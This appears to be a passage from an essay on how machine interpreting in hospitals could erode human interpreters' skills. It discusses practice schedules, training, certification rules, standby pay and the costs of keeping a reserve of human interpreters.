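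Half an hour without captions every two weeks adds up to 13 hours a year per interpreter, which costs $520 at $40 an hour. The trials involved beginners learning fixed procedures, so this schedule is only a starting point.

The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance for airlines from the US aviation regulator, warns that exercises pilots know well may not measure their true skill, and also recommends unexpected ones. The pilots Casner and colleagues tested had more trouble with the thinking than with handling the controls. A standby interpreter might therefore practise joining a recorded conversation that a machine has been misinterpreting for six minutes, and working out what the patient now believes. AI could help produce such material cheaply, and on SlatorPod's *The Interpreting SAFE AI Task Force*, Katharine Allen of Boostlingo suggested using it to simulate practice scenarios.

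### Learning to interpret before using the tools

Schools could teach students to interpret unaided before introducing live AI prompts. People learn a skill by doing the difficult part themselves, and students who can read every number on a screen don't need to remember any.

Experiments in other subjects support this reasoning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes high-school students who did better at maths practice with unrestricted AI, but when it was taken away did worse than students who had never had it. An AI tutor designed to guide students largely removed the harm. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), a series of randomised experiments with 1,222 people, performance on maths and reading tasks also dropped after the AI was removed. Scientific American describes a trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers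 did a coding task. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had learned, compared with 67% for those without. None of these experiments made the comparison an interpreting school would want, between teaching a skill unaided first and teaching it alongside the tool from the start.

Interpreting schools may not have to ban AI tools. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, ran an experiment on fraction arithmetic with 704 people, including a comparison group. Most had an AI assistant that gave hints unless they asked for the full answer. Between exercises, some of them saw a message about how heavily they had relied on the assistant and what this meant for their learning. The message roughly halved their odds of asking for full answers and raised their odds of success on a later unaided test by about 50%. Awarding more points for answers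 reached with less help made no detectable difference.

A training tool for interpreters could similarly hide its captions until the student asks for one, and afterwards report how often she asked. The count alone may be a poor guide to her learning, though. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), later skill was more closely linked to how much reasoning people did themselves than to how often they asked for help. A student who tries to recall a number before looking at the screen may therefore learn more than one who reads along. Encouraging this habit would cost a school little, since it already pays for the teaching.

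### Reserving ordinary calls for people

A hospital could send some routine calls to interpreters even when the machine could handle them. Interpreters would practise on real conversations, and beginners would have safe work to start with. Each hour reserved for interpreters would cost $40, minus what the machine would have cost for that hour.

Aviation is the usual model. *Flying the Needles* suggests that long-haul pilots should also fly shorter routes, where they land more often. In non-binding guidance, the FAA asks airlines to encourage manual flying when conditions allow, but advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (Marchi and Corbetta, 2026) reports a survey of 118 lung specialists, in which 84% wanted training sessions without AI and 70% supported rules that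 would include a minimum number of procedures without it. The paper cites an FAA requirement for minimum hours of manual flying as a precedent, but the FAA's guidance advises against that kind of quota.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends alternating assisted and unaided work but does not test it. The Polish colonoscopists were already alternating, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, alternation was not enough to prevent it.

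Reserving calls for human interpreters could produce information that partly offsets the expense. If the hospital picked these calls at random and recorded them with consent, it could compare how often people and machines make serious errors in the same kind of call.

### Training and tests for overseers

Interpreters who monitor machines could train on recordings of the product's actual errors. This would teach them where to direct their attention, which unaided practice may not. Sánchez describes a discouraging medical trial in which wrong advice from an AI model still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Training on errors could still help interpreters, and hours of practice on one product's mistakes may work better than general lessons about AI. But a bilingual person would have to find and label the errors, and do it again whenever the vendor changed the software.

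A periodic test without tools would show which interpreters need more practice. Frank and Kluge's results suggest that such a test would maintain skills less well than practice would. A one-hour test with two assessors would cost $120 in wages. A failed test should lead to paid retraining. Otherwise interpreters would have good reason to dread the test, and a hospital with only two Somali interpreters would be tempted to ignore a failure.

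### What schools and certifying bodies require

The Certification Commission for Healthcare Interpreters (CCHI), an American body, requires a new exam only if an interpreter's certificate has lapsed, according to its *renewal process*. My Next Move's *Certification* page confirms that re-examination is not a route to renewal. Every four years, according to CCHI's *Renewal At a Glance*, an interpreter must pay $300 and have done at least 40 hours of healthcare interpreting, paid or voluntary.

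CCHI's requirement of 40 hours of work experience over four years averages less than 12 minutes a week. An interpreter could do all 40 hours in the first month and then none for almost four years. The rules do at least exclude time spent managing or teaching.

CCHI also requires 32 hours of continuing education, of which only 4 must be practical training in interpreting skills. CCHI's *Continuing Education* rules exclude self-study, so practising alone at home, which worked for the surgical beginners, probably wouldn't count. The Illinois Deaf and Hard of Hearing Commission's *Continuing Education Requirements* also require sign language interpreters to complete training to renew their licences.

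European conference interpreting courses concentrate on the basics. EMCI's *Core curriculum*, which a group of European universities share for their master's courses, consists of theory, practice, consecutive and simultaneous interpreting, and the workings of the EU and international organisations. It does not include AI tools, though universities can offer optional courses. In EMCI's final exam, students interpret a five-to-seven-minute speech consecutively and a ten-minute speech simultaneously before a panel made up mostly of experienced interpreters. The exam is a demanding test of new graduates' skills, but it cannot show whether they still have those skills ten years later.

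Some interpreting schools are adding technology to their training. Prandi, Torresi and Spinolo (2026), in *Interpreting in the age of AI*, describe a curriculum at the University of Bologna that has covered AI tools and live subtitling since the 2024/25 academic year. According to the university's *Second Cycle Degree/Two Year Master in Interpreting*, it runs alongside the conference interpreting curriculum. Bologna could therefore compare how well students from each curriculum interpret unaided at graduation, although those who choose the technology curriculum may differ from the others at the start. University of Leeds' *Conference Interpreting Professionalisation Talk 2025-26* warned master's students about gradual deskilling, and ITI, a British professional body, ran an optional course on AI tools for working interpreters in early 2026.

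### Would interpreters be left with better work?

Interpreters lose practice at interpreting when they stop taking routine calls. Supporters of AI often argue that it frees skilled people to concentrate on harder work, but this loss of practice makes medicine a weak comparison for interpreting. In medicine, *Deskilling dilemma* expects clinicians to spend more time supervising AI, and *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* describes how AI could take over documentation, billing and scheduling. Doctors can stop filling in forms without losing practice at diagnosis.

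Experienced people can also forget the basics. Scientific American describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. Once they no longer had it, they couldn't remember how to do several routine tasks.

Interpreting only the harder calls is also more tiring. Simultaneous interpreters usually swap every 20 to 30 minutes, according to The Linguist, a professional magazine. A hospital interpreter often works alone, and a call about parking lets her rest after interpreting a cancer diagnosis. If AI takes the easy calls, her employer should give her breaks in their place, which would use up some of the savings from using AI.

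Pay may not rise enough to make up for lost hours. An interpreter who loses 70% of her hours would have to charge more than three times as much for the rest to earn the same. Jonathan Downie, an interpreter and researcher, advised colleagues in 2024 to consider specialising. He acknowledged that this is hard for people who spend most of their income on bills and food, and he knew interpreters who had left the sector.

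Beginners have the least to gain from harder work. They could start on routine calls reserved for human interpreters, with a qualified interpreter listening, but the hospital would then pay two people for a conversation that a machine might have handled alone.

### How to share 750 hours

Suppose 100 interpreters each work 25 hours a week, or 2,500 hours in total, and machines take over 70% of the work. The employer can divide the remaining 750 hours among all 100 interpreters, give them all to 30, or choose something in between. The table assumes that interpreters get no pay for waiting and are spread evenly over ten languages.

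| | Keep 100 | Keep 60 | Keep 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting per person each week | 7.5 hours | 12.5 hours | 25 hours |
| Weekly income at $40 an hour | $300 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Share of all calls they could cover at 25 hours each if the machine failed | 100% | 60% | 30% |
| Interpreters for each language | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Hours a week with someone available in each language, of 168 | 168 | 150 | 75 |

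The 30 interpreters get the most practice and a living wage, but they can cover each language for less than half the week. Handovers make the shortage worse. If the machine passes on a tenth of its 1,750 hours, interpreters have to cover another 175 hours at short notice. That adds less than 2 hours each for 100 interpreters but nearly 6 for 30, whose time is already full, so patients would have to wait.

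Keeping all 100 interpreters gives the hospital a proper reserve, but nobody knows whether 7.5 hours of work a week is enough to keep an interpreter ready for an emergency. CCHI's rules would not reveal a problem, since an interpreter working these hours would meet the four-year work requirement in less than six weeks. Interpreters also may not stay long, because few people can live on $300 a week. Those with the best alternatives would probably leave first, and the hospital could shrink towards 30 interpreters without having chosen which ones to keep.

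Conference organisers can sometimes wait for interpreters to become available again. rpstranslations describes an organiser whose event with AI interpreting went badly. The organiser's clients then wanted a human team for two events the following year. A hospital whose AI interpreting fails at night, however, needs an interpreter within minutes.

### Who pays for the reserve

Standby pay would make it easier for the 100 interpreters to stay. If each were on call at half pay for the 17.5 hours a week of interpreting that the machine took over from her, her weekly income would rise from $300 to $650, and the reserve would cost $35,000 a week. That is $20 for each of the machine's 1,750 hours, or 33 cents a minute, compared with $2 to $5 a minute for a human interpreter by phone. Keeping 60 interpreters on the same terms would add 14 cents to each machine minute.

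Interpreters on standby should spend some of their waiting time practising, because being paid to stay available does not maintain their skills. An hour's practice during a quiet shift would add almost nothing to the wage bill.

There is a good case that the price of machine interpreting should include the cost of keeping backup interpreters in practice. A vendor that advertises human backup is selling access to interpreters as well as software. If it relies on other employers to give those interpreters regular work, its low price leaves out part of what the service costs. Hospitals could require vendors to have a minimum number of interpreters on duty in each language, and pay more for the contract.

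Each hospital would still rather have someone else maintain the reserve of interpreters. Hospitals could share the cost by pooling their interpreters, as the Health Care Interpreter Network already does, or a government could fund the reserve by charging every vendor the same fee per minute. Public money may be the only way to retain interpreters of languages too rare for any single hospital to support.

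Interpreters currently pay for much of their own training. For example, De La Mora Training's *100-Hour Court Interpreter Training Program*, which prepares people for certification exams, costs $6,000. The interpreter working 25 hours a week would take six weeks to earn that much, and the one working 7.5 hours a week would take twenty.

### The case for spending the money elsewhere

The $35,000 a week could instead pay for 350 to 875 twenty-minute phone consultations, at $40 to $100 each, with patients who now get no interpreter. Better software could help even more people by preventing errors that nobody would have noticed.

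The evidence that AI causes deskilling is also limited. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the field evidence as one contested observational study, a template from aviation and some small or correlational findings. It contrasts these with a large body of research on earlier technologies that points the other way. Nobody has measured deskilling from AI in interpreters, so a hospital might reasonably refuse to pay to prevent it.

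This is a stronger argument against elaborate retraining than against the reserve. Even if interpreters never lose any skill, someone has to take over when the machine fails. As machines improve, they should need fewer handovers, and the hospital can shrink the reserve. Rebuilding the reserve would take much longer than shrinking it, since a master's course like Bologna's lasts two years and graduates then need experience.

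Widening access and keeping interpreters skilled don't always compete for money. The extra 350 to 875 consultations would give each of 100 interpreters one to three more hours of practice a week. This works only if there are interpreters to hire. A hospital could probably keep a small reserve of Spanish interpreters and spend the rest of the money on patients who now go without an interpreter. For Khmu, there may be only one interpreter within reach, and paying her to stay on call may help patients more than spending the same money on software that has very few recordings to be trained on.
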